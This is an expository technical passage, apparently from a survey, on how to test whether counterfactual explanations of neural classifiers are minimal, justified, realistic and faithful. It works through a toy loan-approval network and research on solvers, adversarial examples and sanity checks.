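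They tested three editors on film reviews and on newsgroup posts covering 20 topics. TextFooler, the third editor, makes adversarial examples by replacing influential words with synonyms. The table gives the average inconsistency, in tokens, after one return trip.

| Editor | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 0.86 | 11.11 |
| Polyjuice | 6.21 | 0.99 |
| TextFooler | 0.01 | 0.04 |

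Testing an editor on only one return trip can make it look better than it is. When Filandrianos and colleagues added a second step for the film reviews, MiCE's average over the two steps rose to 5.95, so the second step alone must have averaged about 11. They suggest that leftover original text makes it easy to return to the original class and hard to leave it again.

A positive score proves that the return edit was too large. It is evidence against the editor in general, but it doesn't show that the first edit, the one offered as the explanation, was too large. The proof also requires that A was a valid answer. In its original form, MiCE aims for the class that the classifier ranks second, and with 20 topics this may not be the topic of A. Part of its score of 11.11 on newsgroup posts may therefore come from aiming at a harder class. Filandrianos and colleagues also attribute this score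 to the fixed target class.

An inconsistency score of zero does not show that a change was the smallest that would work. Suppose a generator returns "debt 20" for the refused applicant and then, given the applicant with debt 20, returns "debt 36" as the change that would lead to a refusal. Both are changes of 16, so the inconsistency is zero, although a debt just above 30 would have been enough for the refusal and "debt 20" has an excess of 11. TextFooler's scores near zero are also weak evidence in its favour, since it changed the classifier's output for only 62% of the film reviews.

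The method makes a fair comparison because A is a real review, so it already reads naturally. An unrestricted search might find a smaller change than an editor by inserting random characters, which the editor was right to avoid.

### Trying every closer input, or a sample of them

If there are few possible inputs, the tester can try them all in order of distance. There are 40 ways to change the applicant's income and debt by whole thousands within a distance of 4, and the bank refuses all of them. It approves six of the 20 changes at distance 5, including "debt 41". These 60 runs prove that no change in whole thousands smaller than 5 would get the applicant approved.

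The number of possible changes soon becomes too large to check. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are 20,875 ways to change up to three of them, which is feasible to check, but about $10^{15}$ possible inputs. A 204-word review with 10,000 possible replacements for each word has about two million one-word substitutions and two trillion two-word ones.

Sampling is the obvious alternative, and Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, explain what to sample. They consider networks with two possible outputs and counterfactuals that a generator presents as the nearest. Such a counterfactual, they argue, asserts that every input closer to the original keeps the original output. If $B$ is the set of closer inputs, its faithfulness is

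$$m^s(x) = \Pr_{x' \in B}\bigl(f(x') = f(x)\bigr),$$

the probability that an input drawn from $B$ gets the same output as the original. They call this quantity sufficiency.

This can be worked out exactly for the loan network. If the tester draws applicants evenly from those less than an L1 distance $r$ away, their values of $d$ are spread evenly between $4 - r$ and $4 + r$. The bank refuses applicants whose $d$ is between −1 and 10.

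- For "debt 20", $r$ is 16 and $d$ runs from −12 to 20, so the sufficiency is 11/32, or 34%.
- For "debt 30", $r$ is 6 and $d$ runs from −2 to 10, so it is 11/12, or 92%.
- For "debt 41", $r$ is 5 and $d$ runs from −1 to 9, so it is 100%.

Fifty random draws would show about 99% of the time that "debt 30" is a larger change than necessary. But random draws are nearly useless when there are many features. Suppose an input has 100 features, the distance is L2, the decision boundary is flat, and the counterfactual is twice as far away as necessary. Then fewer than one in a million of the inputs closer than the counterfactual are on the far side of the boundary, so a thousand draws would almost certainly find none.

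Dasgupta and colleagues draw from the inputs that occur in practice, which can change the result. No real applicant in the bank's data has a debt above his income, and every real applicant closer than "debt 30" is refused, so the sufficiency of "debt 30" is 100%. The even sample tests what the network would do with any input, including the strange ones that make "debt 41" work.

Real data can also be too sparse for this test. Dasgupta and colleagues' estimator gives a score of zero when no other sampled input falls inside $B$. A counterfactual very close to the original has a small $B$, so it could score zero because it is close. Generating new inputs inside $B$ avoids this, but then the tester has to decide which ones are realistic.

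### Solving for the nearest counterfactual

An exact solver can rule out all the closer inputs without trying them one by one. It relies on the fact that a ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the network is a simple linear formula. The loan network has two ReLUs and so four activation patterns:

| $\mathrm{ReLU}(d)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-d)$ | Range of $d$ | Score | Approves when | Cheapest change |
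|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 1 or more | $d - 10$ | $d \ge 10$ | 6 |
| on | on | 0 to 1 | $-4d - 5$ | never | none |
| off | on | 0 or less | $-5d - 5$ | $d \le -1$ | 5 |
| off | off | impossible | – | – | none |

The smallest value in the last column is 5, which proves that "debt 41" is minimal under L1, for fractional amounts as well as whole thousands. It follows that "debt 30" has an excess of 1 and "debt 20" an excess of 11.

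Twenty ReLUs already have about a million patterns, so solvers try to avoid examining each one. Karimi and colleagues built MACE, which translates the network into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. MACE checks whether any valid counterfactual lies within a given distance, then repeatedly halves the range that could contain the smallest such distance. For the loan applicant, starting from the known counterfactual at distance 16, the solver would find one within 8, none within 4, one within 6, one within 5 and none within 4.5. The nearest counterfactual must then be more than 4.5 and at most 5 away.

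Testing an existing explanation takes only one such question. For "debt 30", we ask whether any valid counterfactual lies within a distance of 5.99. The solver finds one, so "debt 30" is not the smallest change that works. For "debt 41", we ask the same question with a distance of 4.99. The solver proves that none exists, so the excess is less than 0.01.

Karimi and colleagues compared MACE with simply picking the nearest person in the dataset who got the other output. The networks had two layers of ten units. Under L1, MACE's counterfactuals were on average 93% closer on the Adult census data and 96% closer on data about borrowers, but only 3% closer on COMPAS, a dataset about defendants awaiting trial. COMPAS has few features, so it probably already contains someone very similar to most defendants. When MACE stopped halving at a tolerance of 0.001 instead of 0.00001, the improvement on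 the borrower data fell from 96% to 85%. On logistic regression, a simpler model, they could also compare MACE with an optimisation-based method, and its counterfactuals were 5% closer on Adult, 42% closer on the borrower data and 10% closer on COMPAS.

SMT solvers are slow, and even a network with 20 units can keep one running indefinitely. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, turned to mixed-integer programming, which optimises a quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. They give each ReLU a switch $b$ that is either 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input $z$ must lie between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ below zero and $u$ above it, its output $\hat z$ satisfies

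$$\hat z \ge 0, \qquad \hat z \ge z, \qquad \hat z \le u\,b, \qquad \hat z \le z - l\,(1 - b).$$

These constraints force $\hat z = z$ when $b = 1$ and $\hat z = 0$ when $b = 0$, exactly as in the network.

Tight bounds eliminate most of the solver's search. Within a distance of 3 from the refused applicant, $d$ lies between 1 and 7. The first ReLU must then be on and the second off, so the score is $d - 10$, which is at most −3. The solver can rule out this region without trying the on and off cases for either ReLU. For this reason, one version of the method starts with a very small distance and doubles it until it finds a counterfactual.

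Mohammadi and colleagues found that their method was much faster than MACE on networks with two layers of ten units. It also produced closer counterfactuals than DiCE, a popular method that follows the network's gradients. On wider and deeper networks, DiCE scaled better, but its counterfactuals were much farther from the original input. In the worst case, the running time of every known exact method grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

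The guarantee is also weaker in practice because rounding errors build up in deep networks. As Mohammadi and colleagues added layers to networks for the COMPAS data, one version of their method, which in theory should never fail, returned valid counterfactuals for only 93.7% of people on average. Rounding errors also made some counterfactuals farther from the original input than they should have been. Rerunning the network can confirm that a counterfactual is valid, but not that it is the closest one. Running a second solver and a few heuristics is a sensible precaution, since any closer valid input they find shows that the first solver's result was not the closest.

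When a network is too large for the nearest counterfactual to be computed exactly, the best available reference is the closest valid counterfactual that any method has found. Pal and colleagues judged closeness this way. The true nearest counterfactual may be closer still, so this comparison can only underestimate how much larger a change is than it needs to be.

Some generators are designed to produce larger changes than necessary. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives people a path of counterfactuals, starting near the original input and ending at a typical member of the target class. Those farther along the path should be more realistic and more likely to stay valid after the bank retrains its network. Being distant doesn't make them false unless someone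 presents them as the smallest change that works.

An explanation that claims to be the smallest should also state which changes it allows. Karimi and colleagues took the people whose nearest counterfactual under L1 had involved a change of age, and forbade that change. The distance to the nearest counterfactual roughly doubled on average. The refused applicant could reasonably rule out borrowing more or earning less. Only the approvals at $d \ge 10$ then remain. The nearest of them is at distance 6, so "debt 30" has no excess.

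## Is the counterfactual an explanation or an adversarial example?

"Debt 41" is valid, and no smaller change would get the applicant approved. It still looks like a way to trick the bank, because he would get the loan by taking on more debt. People who attack neural networks look for inputs like this, called adversarial examples. Researchers have generated them by search since 2014, three years before Wachter and colleagues published their method.

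Searches for counterfactuals and for adversarial examples solve the same problem. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) write it as finding the closest input that the network assigns to some other class, which is also how the first section defined a counterfactual. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) points out that programs for either purpose minimise the same kind of sum as Wachter's search, with one penalty for missing the target and another for moving away from the original input. The sum doesn't depend on whether the person running the search wants to explain the decision or exploit it.

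### How similar the results are

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two searches return the same input. They replaced the network near the original input by a linear formula, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. With a squared straight-line distance, Wachter's search then changes the input by

$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2 + \lambda}\, w,$$

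where $s$ is the target score and $\lambda$ now multiplies the distance, so a small $\lambda$ pulls the result closer to the target. The attack DeepFool changes the input by $-f(x)\,w / \lVert w \rVert^2$. The direction is the same, and so is the length when $s = 0$ and $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. (Pawelczyk and colleagues print a different value of $\lambda$ for the exact match, but it doesn't fit their own formula for $\delta$.) An attack by Carlini and Wagner also moves the input along $w$, by an amount that its user can set to give the same result.

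For the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 36, the loan network's score is locally $u - v - 10$, so $w = (1, -1)$ and $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 2$. DeepFool raises his income by 3 and lowers his debt by 3, which brings $d$ to 10 and gets him approved. Wachter's search approaches the same counterfactual as $\lambda$ shrinks. DeepFool gives a sensible answer here even though it is an adversarial attack, while the exact solver, which was designed for explanations, suggests raising his debt from 36 to 41.

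Pawelczyk and colleagues give upper bounds on how far apart the two results can be when the settings don't match. With $\lambda = 1$, Wachter's search changes the applicant's income and debt by only 2 each, and its result is 1.41 from DeepFool's, within the bound of 4.24. None of the distances Pawelczyk and colleagues measured on three datasets exceeded the bounds. This is weak evidence that the results are similar, because the proof guarantees that the distances stay within the bounds for linear models, and the bounds were loose on the Adult data.

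Their rank correlations are more informative. They ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then compared the rankings. On neural networks, Wachter's search had correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 with the two attacks. C-CHVAE, a counterfactual generator that searches among the inputs a generative model can produce, had correlations of 0.98 to 1.00 with an attack that searches in the same way. C-CHVAE and that attack solve an identical problem if they share a generative model and every feature may change. Correlations between the two kinds of search were only 0.63 to 0.74. The rankings evidently depend more on how a method searches than on whether it was designed to explain or to attack.

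### What might separate the two

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but saw two differences, one of which was the distance measure. Attacks on image classifiers usually make tiny changes to many pixels, whereas Wachter and colleagues recommended a distance that favours changing few features. Browne and Swift respond that Su and colleagues could usually make a network misclassify an image by changing a single pixel. Such a change is sparse and visible, but it explains nothing. "Debt 41" also changes only one feature.

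Browne and Swift dispute the other difference, that adversarial images don't come from "possible worlds" because they lie outside the space of real images. They reply that people have printed adversarial images, photographed them with poor cameras and still fooled the classifier. The loan example is even clearer. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 41 could exist, since many people owe more than they earn in a year, but the bank's training data contains no one like him.

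Browne and Swift think the difference between an explanation and an adversarial example lies in what the features mean. An applicant can learn from a change in income or debt because both mean something to him, but the redness of one pixel means almost nothing, so changing it can't explain why a network labelled a photograph "building". They suggest describing counterfactuals in terms of the network's internal units. For example, the label would have been "car" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. This works only if the units have clear meanings, and many don't. One unit, for instance, responds to cats, foxes and cars.

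Freiesleben objects that attackers also work with meaningful features. For example, a loan applicant might get a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has. This is an attack, even though everyone understands what a pet is. On Browne and Swift's view, "debt 41" is a good explanation. They would probably accept that, since they count a counterfactual as explanatory if it reveals that race was the deciding factor in a hiring decision, even if it only justifies disregarding the decision.

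Freiesleben argues that adversarial examples must be misclassified, but counterfactuals need not be. If a network were always right, a search could still find counterfactuals for it, such as a nine that looks similar to a given three, but there would be no adversarial examples. Freiesleben also notes a lesser difference, that a counterfactual must be the closest input with another output, while an adversarial example only has to lie within some chosen distance of the original input.

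This account also suggests why the same search tends to produce explanations for tables and attacks for images. Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with another label is therefore likely to lie where the network had no training examples and its output is unreliable. This is less likely for tables, which usually have fewer features and simpler relationships between them, but the loan network shows that it can happen with only two features.

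By Freiesleben's definitions, "debt 41" is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example if the bank should refuse such an applicant. "Debt 30" is neither, because the approval is presumably correct and a closer valid change exists. Freiesleben allows, though, that an input slightly farther than the closest one can still be a relevant explanation.

The right loan decision is harder to establish than the right label for a digit. Anyone can see that a slightly altered nine is still a nine, but whether the bank should approve a loan depends largely on whether the applicant would repay it, and nobody finds that out about the people it refuses. Browne and Swift similarly argue that when an institution uses predictions to make decisions, there is no independent truth to compare them with. A practical test needs a substitute for that truth, and the training data is the obvious place to look for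 one.

### Is there a path to a real case?

*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel et al., 2019) argues that a counterfactual should be connected to a real example. A training example $a$ justifies a counterfactual $e$ if the network classifies $a$ correctly, gives $e$ the same output, and keeps giving that output along some continuous path between them, not necessarily a straight one. If no training example justifies a counterfactual, the network's output there may be an accident of training. Laugel et al. warn that an explanation unsupported by any existing medical case would be useless to a physician and might be very dangerous.

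In the bank's training data, every applicant whom the network approves has $d \ge 10$. "Debt 41" has $d = -1$. Any continuous path from it to one of those applicants passes through every value of $d$ between $-1$ and 10, where the network refuses, so "debt 41" is unjustified. For "debt 30", suppose the data includes an applicant with income 42 and debt 30, whom the network rightly approves. As income rises from 40 to 42, $d$ rises from 10 to 12 and the network approves throughout, so "debt 30" is justified.

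A tester can't run the network at every point on a path. Laugel and colleagues therefore use an $\epsilon$-chain, a finite sequence of inputs that all have the same output, each less than $\epsilon$ from the next. If $\epsilon$ is too large, the chain can jump over a band of inputs with other outputs. With $\epsilon = 12$, the chain could go from "debt 41" to "debt 30" in a single step.

Their local risk assessment estimates how common unjustified counterfactuals are around a given input:

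1. Find $a_0$, the nearest training example that the network correctly assigns to the other class.
2. Draw many inputs evenly from the ball that is centred on the original input and reaches as far as $a_0$, and run the network on each.
3. Measure the distance from each drawn input to its nearest neighbour, and set $\epsilon$ to the largest of these distances.
4. Keep the inputs that have the same output as $a_0$, add $a_0$ itself, and group them with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm. With a minimum group size of two, DBSCAN puts inputs in the same cluster when an $\epsilon$-chain joins them. The inputs in $a_0$'s cluster are justified.
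5. Search farther out for the other clusters, because a chain may leave the ball or lead to a different training example. Draw inputs from the shell between $a_0$ and the next-nearest suitable example, see which clusters they connect, and repeat with wider shells. A cluster is unjustified if it stops growing, or if the training examples run out, before it connects to one.

The procedure gives two scores. $S$ is 1 if any input from the original ball is unjustified, and 0 otherwise. $R$ is the fraction of unjustified inputs among those in the ball that have the other output.

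Suppose the refused applicant's $a_0$ is the customer with an income of 42 and a debt of 30, at an L1 distance of 8. The values of $d$ in the ball are spread evenly from −4 to 12. Of 1,600 draws, about 300 have $d \le -1$ and about 200 have $d \ge 10$. These two groups of approvals are at least 11 apart, far more than the distance between neighbouring draws, so DBSCAN keeps them separate. Wider shells add approvals to both groups but never close the gap. The 300 approvals with $d \le -1$ are therefore unjustified, which gives $S = 1$ and $R = 300/500 = 60\%$.

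The table shows the results of Laugel and colleagues, averaged over test instances and ten runs for each.

| Data and classifier | Instances with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | Average $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 6.1% |
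| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

The percentages in the middle column, from 29% to 81%, are less alarming than they sound because a single stray input is enough for an instance to count, as the iris data shows. The procedure itself may also produce some strays. Step 3 measures distances to neighbours with either output, so an input near the boundary can be more than $\epsilon$ from every other input with its own output.

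Laugel and colleagues then tested whether generators return unjustified counterfactuals by running three of them on only the instances with $R$ of at least 25%. Between 63% and 100% of the counterfactuals were justified, depending on the generator and the data. The lowest figure comes from the iris data and probably rests on very few cases, because an average $R$ of 0.05% means that hardly any flowers can reach 25%. On the recidivism data, where the average $R$ was highest, 94% to 98% were justified. So a generator may still return mostly justified counterfactuals even when there are many unjustified inputs nearby.

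The generator HCLS, which looks for inputs that the classifier assigns to the new class with high confidence, did slightly better than Growing Spheres, which looks for the closest input assigned to that class. Laugel and colleagues suggest that HCLS is more likely to avoid unjustified regions because it goes farther from the original input. Justification and minimality can conflict, as they do for "debt 30" and "debt 41".

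None of these five classifiers was a neural network. Four were random forests with 200 trees, and all the datasets had few features. The procedure would be hard to use on images, because the number of draws needed to fill a ball grows exponentially with the number of features. To check a single counterfactual, a tester could instead run the network at closely spaced points on a straight line from the counterfactual to a training example of the target class. If the predicted class never changes along the line, the counterfactual is very probably justified. It may still be justified if the class does change, because another path may connect the two points without a change.

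Even a justified counterfactual may be adversarial. Laugel and colleagues mention ongoing experiments suggesting that adversarial examples meet their definition of justified. A justified counterfactual can also be far from any real case. The loan network approves an applicant with an income of five million and no debt, and a path of approved inputs connects him to ordinary customers. Some classifiers can't produce unjustified counterfactuals. Logistic regression has a single flat boundary, so all the inputs on one side are connected. If a classifier copies the label of the nearest training example, the label stays the same along the straight path from the counterfactual to that example.

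### Checks for images

A counterfactual is distributionally valid if it could pass for an ordinary member of its new class. To test this, we can measure how typical it is, for example by its distance to the nearest training example of that class. We then compute the same measure for real members of the class that were kept out of training, and reject the counterfactual if it is less typical than, say, 95% of them. "Debt 41" is at least 11 from every approved customer in the training data, while "debt 30" is 2 from the approved customer who earns 42. If 95% of the held-out approved customers are within 3 of one in the training data, "debt 30" passes and "debt 41" fails. The comparison has to be with the new class, because a nine changed just enough that the network classifies it as a seven may still be a realistic digit without being a realistic seven.

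Many image counterfactual generators use a generative model to keep their results realistic, which creates a problem discussed in the next section. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) warn that standard gradient-based searches tend to produce adversarial examples, so they search over a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) present ACE, which turns an adversarial attack into a meaningful change by filtering it through a diffusion model, a model that generates images by removing noise.

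Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a classifier's output fluctuates even among realistic images, so the smallest realistic change that produces the new output may work because of a local irregularity in the network. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, therefore also require realistic images very close to the counterfactual to get the new output. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* applies the idea to graphs such as molecules, but requires this only of most neighbours.

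If we count every nearby applicant as realistic, "debt 30" and "debt 41" both fail, because each lies exactly on the boundary and the network refuses half of the applicants around it. "Debt 44" passes, since the network approves everyone less than 3 away, but it is no more sensible than "debt 41". The condition can detect small pockets of unreliable output, but not large regions where the network is wrong.

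Since nobody can list all the realistic images near a counterfactual, both papers use a substitute, the non-adversarial rate. The tester trains a second network to imitate the original, starting from different random weights, then tests the copy on every counterfactual that changed the original's output. A change that works only because of quirks in the original's weights is unlikely to work on the copy. If 80 of 100 attempts change the original's output and 60 of those also change the copy's, the non-adversarial rate is 60/80, or 75%.

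The 2025 paper compared four methods on a classifier that detects smiles. It also tested the methods on a version of the data in which a copyright tag added to the photographs correlated with smiling.

| Method | Output changed, plain photos | Non-adversarial rate, plain photos | Output changed, tagged photos | Non-adversarial rate, tagged photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99% | 98% | 34% | 56% |
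| DiME | 100% | 91% | 89% | 12% |
| FastDiME | 100% | 78% | 58% | 15% |
| SCE | 81% | 93% | 94% | 100% |

All four methods use a generative model, so realism alone doesn't prevent adversarial results. It does help, though. Without the generative model, SCE's non-adversarial rate on simple artificial images of squares fell from 96.1% to 41.4%. SCE, which Bender and colleagues designed, has an advantage in this test because it searches on a smoothed copy of the network and the test uses another copy.

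The rate is misleading without the share of attempts that succeeded. On the squares, ACE scored 100%, but it changed the output for only 3.4% of the images. A related measure, the non-adversarial flip rate, avoids this problem by dividing by all attempts, which gives 60% in the example with 100 attempts.

A counterfactual can also pass this test and still be adversarial. Bender and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that a meaningless pattern would pass if it fooled every classifier trained on the same data. They suspect that this partly explains SCE's high scores, because SCE often painted masks and textures onto faces. They prefer to retrain the classifier on the counterfactuals, with labels supplied by a teacher, and measure how much of its error disappears. For a classifier of hair colour, SCE had a higher non-adversarial rate than their new method, DiDAE (96.5% against 82.7%),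 but removed less of the error (23.4% against 35.5%). The reduction in error measures how useful a set of counterfactuals is for repairing the classifier, but doesn't show whether any particular one is true.

Conversely, a counterfactual can fail the test and still be true of the original network. Suppose the copy of the loan network learns only from real applicants and scores everyone as $d - 10$. It makes the same decision as the original for every applicant whose debt is no higher than his income, but it refuses "debt 41". If it had also trained on invented applicants with debts above their incomes, it would probably have learned to approve "debt 41". The test result therefore depends on how the tester trained the copy, even though the bank's network approves "debt 41" either way.

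### Who should receive "debt 41"?

"Debt 41" is the most useful of the valid answers for an engineer who maintains the loan network. It shows that the network approves people because they owe more than they earn. Neither "debt 30" nor the network's accuracy on the bank's past applicants would have shown this. Bender and colleagues argued in 2025 that a counterfactual has to expose a classifier's reliance on the wrong features, and that doing so matters more than image quality. A generator that discards every unjustified or unrealistic result would hide the fault from the engineer who could fix it.

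"Debt 41" is worthless as advice, because the applicant's loan would depend on nobody at the bank noticing the fault. He learns nothing from it about what separates the customers the bank usually approves from those it refuses. He could also use it to cheat by declaring a debt of 41 without borrowing anything, since a bank may not check whether someone has overstated his debts. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers trick their own models by issuing counterfactual explanations, and a bank that sent out "debt 41" would be showing its customers how to trick its model.

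The bank should therefore report "debt 41" to its engineers and send "debt 30" to the applicant. In its letter, the bank can truthfully describe "debt 30" as the smallest change that connects him to customers it has rightly approved, but not as the smallest change that would get him approved.

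## Does the explanation depend on the network or only on the generator?

A generator could have produced "debt 30" without ever running the bank's network. Suppose it has learned from past records that approved customers always earn at least 10 thousand more than they owe. It subtracts 10 thousand from any applicant's income and returns the result as the debt the applicant should have. It returns "debt 30" for the refused applicant, and would still do so if the bank replaced its network.

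The answer is still true of the current network, as running the network once confirms. A generator of this kind does more harm when it changes features the network doesn't use. Suppose the bank also records age, which its network doesn't use, and customers with low debts tend to be older. A generator that has learned this pattern might return "debt 30 and age 55". The bank would approve that customer, and such customers exist, but the applicant would wrongly conclude that his age counted against him.

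In a table, restoring the age and rerunning the network exposes the mistake, but an image has no separate column to restore. A program that turns a smiling face into a serious one may also alter the eyes and the lighting, because these vary with the smile in its training photographs. A viewer then can't tell which change the classifier responded to. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that such methods explain one black box with another.

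### What the network has learned about sevens

Altmeyer and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to turn the handwritten nine into a seven. Wachter's method produced a near-copy of the nine. REVISE, which searches among the images that a variational autoencoder (a model that compresses images and reconstructs them) can produce, gave a convincing seven. A third method, Schut, applies an adversarial attack until the network is confident, and its image looked like an adversarial example. All three counterfactuals were valid, so validity couldn't show which one best described the network.

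They distinguish two properties that a good-looking seven might have. Let $p(x \mid y^+)$ be the distribution of real inputs in the target class $y^+$, and let $p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$ be the distribution that the network, with weights $\theta$, has learned for that class. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have been drawn from $p(x \mid y^+)$ and faithful if it could have been drawn from $p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$.

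A classifier doesn't come with a distribution of inputs, so they derive one from its logits, the scores it computes before turning them into probabilities. They define the energy $E_\theta(x \mid y^+)$ as minus the logit of the target class, so inputs with high scores have low energy. They then draw samples by Langevin dynamics, which starts from a random input $x_0$ and repeats the step

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\,\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j \mid y^+) + \epsilon_j r_j.$$

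The middle term moves the input towards a higher score for "seven". The last term adds random noise $r_j$, so that different runs end in different places, and $\epsilon_j$ sets the step size. If $\hat X$ is the set of samples, the unfaithfulness of a counterfactual is its average distance from them:

$$\mathrm{unfaith}(x') = \frac{1}{|\hat X|} \sum_{x \in \hat X} \mathrm{dist}(x', x).$$

Implausibility is the same average taken over real training examples of the target class.

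Their own generator, ECCCo (Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals), uses no separate generative model. It minimises

$$L(f(x'), y^+) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{dist}(x, x') + \lambda_2\,E_\theta(x' \mid y^+) + \lambda_3\,\Omega(x').$$

The first two terms are Wachter's, and the third favours inputs with low energy. The last term, $\Omega$, penalises uncertainty, which ECCCo measures by conformal prediction. This technique uses held-out examples to find the set of labels that are plausible for an input given the network's output, and $\Omega$ grows with the size of that set. A variant, ECCCo+, restricts the search to the main directions in which the data vary.

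The table gives unfaithfulness followed by implausibility, and lower is better for both. The joint energy models in the middle column are networks trained to both classify and generate data.

| Generator | Housing data, ordinary networks | Housing data, joint energy models | Digits, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 / 1.94 | 1.40 / 0.69 | 0.243 / 0.420 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 / 1.20 | 1.28 / 0.60 | 0.246 / 0.306 |
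| REVISE | 3.96 / 0.58 | 1.39 / 0.59 | 0.248 / 0.301 |
| Schut | 4.00 / 1.15 | 1.59 / 1.10 | 0.247 / 0.303 |
| Wachter | 4.04 / 1.13 | 1.71 / 0.99 | 0.247 / 0.344 |

On ordinary networks, ECCCo has the lowest unfaithfulness and the highest implausibility. Altmeyer and colleagues take this to mean that these networks have not learned what realistic inputs look like, and that REVISE hides this. ECCCo's counterfactuals are much more plausible for joint energy models. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) builds on this result by training networks to have plausible counterfactuals.

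The evidence for ECCCo is weaker on images. It leads REVISE by 0.005 on digits, and both score 0.248 on another digit classifier, LeNet-5. Some of ECCCo's advantage also comes from lowering the same energy that the sampler lowers. The measure doesn't detect dependence on a separate model either. Everything REVISE returns has passed through an autoencoder, yet REVISE scores 1.39 on the joint energy models and ECCCo scores 1.40.

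### Do the samples show what a classifier learned?

The measure assumes that inputs with a high score for a class show what the network has learned about that class. We can test this on the loan network by treating its score as the logit for approval, with incomes from 0 to 200 thousand and debts from 0 to 50 thousand. The applicant with the highest income and no debt scores 190, but the one with no income and the highest debt scores 245. Langevin sampling visits each applicant in proportion to $e^s$, so after a long enough run nearly every sample has almost no income and a debt close to 50. By this measure, "debt 41" is then the most faithful of the three valid answers, because its straight-line distance from these samples is about 41, compared with 45 for "debt 30" and 50 for "debt 20".

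That is a fair description of a network with this fault, but a run of practical length would give a different one. The score is lowest at $d = 1$, and a run that starts above that point moves towards high incomes and rarely crosses back. If the starting points are spread evenly, about 87% of runs end near the applicant with an income of 200 and no debt. The average distances are then 149.0 for "debt 41", 147.4 for "debt 30" and 146.8 for "debt 20", which reverses the ranking. Without limits on income and debt, the samples would never settle, because the score keeps rising in both directions.

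Another problem is that the probabilities of a classifier with several logits depend only on the differences between them. If we add an image's total brightness to all ten logits of a digit classifier, the probabilities stay the same for every image, but the sampler is now biased toward bright images. Ordinary training doesn't determine what is added equally to every logit, so two networks that give the same probabilities for every input can produce different samples and different faithfulness scores. A low unfaithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary classifier's explanations are faithful. Joint energy models are less exposed to this problem because their training lowers the energy of real examples and raises that of sampled ones, so their samples reflect something about what the network has learned.

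### Randomising the weights

A more direct check is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether its explanations change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised this test for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an output. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputed the maps after each step. They also randomised single layers, leaving the rest intact.

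Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the network's weights were randomised. Maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Visual inspection was misleading for Integrated Gradients, another common method. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after several blocks of layers were randomised, although the rank correlation between the old and new pixel values had fallen to about zero.

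In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. If an explanation looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it can't reflect the relationship between images and their labels.

The weight test needs some changes before it works for counterfactuals. Every network has a saliency map for every image, but a search for a counterfactual can fail, and a random network may put all images in one class. A counterfactual also copies most of the original image, so two of them will look alike even if the generator altered different things. An adapted version could run as follows:

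1. Choose a set of images and a target class for each, and generate counterfactuals for the trained network.
2. Randomise the weights and run the generator again with the same targets, settings and random seed. Keep the results even if they don't produce the target class.
3. Subtract the original image from each counterfactual, and compare the two changes instead of the two images.
4. Rerun the generator on the trained network with other seeds, to find out how much its changes vary by chance.

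If the changes for the random network resemble those for the trained one about as closely as changes from two different seeds resemble each other, the generator's changes don't depend on the network's weights.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, ran a simpler version. They used a diffusion model, steered by the explained classifier's gradients, to change the subjects of 300 photographs to related classes, such as cheetahs to leopards. Because these gradients are often noisy, the method also uses a helper, a separate classifier with cleaner gradients. It follows the helper's gradient only as far as that gradient lies within 30 degrees of the explained classifier's.

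One of the classifiers the team explained was RandomNet, an untrained network with random weights. None of the resulting counterfactual images made RandomNet output the target class, but five trained classifiers, including the helper, recognised the target class in 14% to 23% of them. When the team removed the helper, these shares fell to between 0% and 4%.

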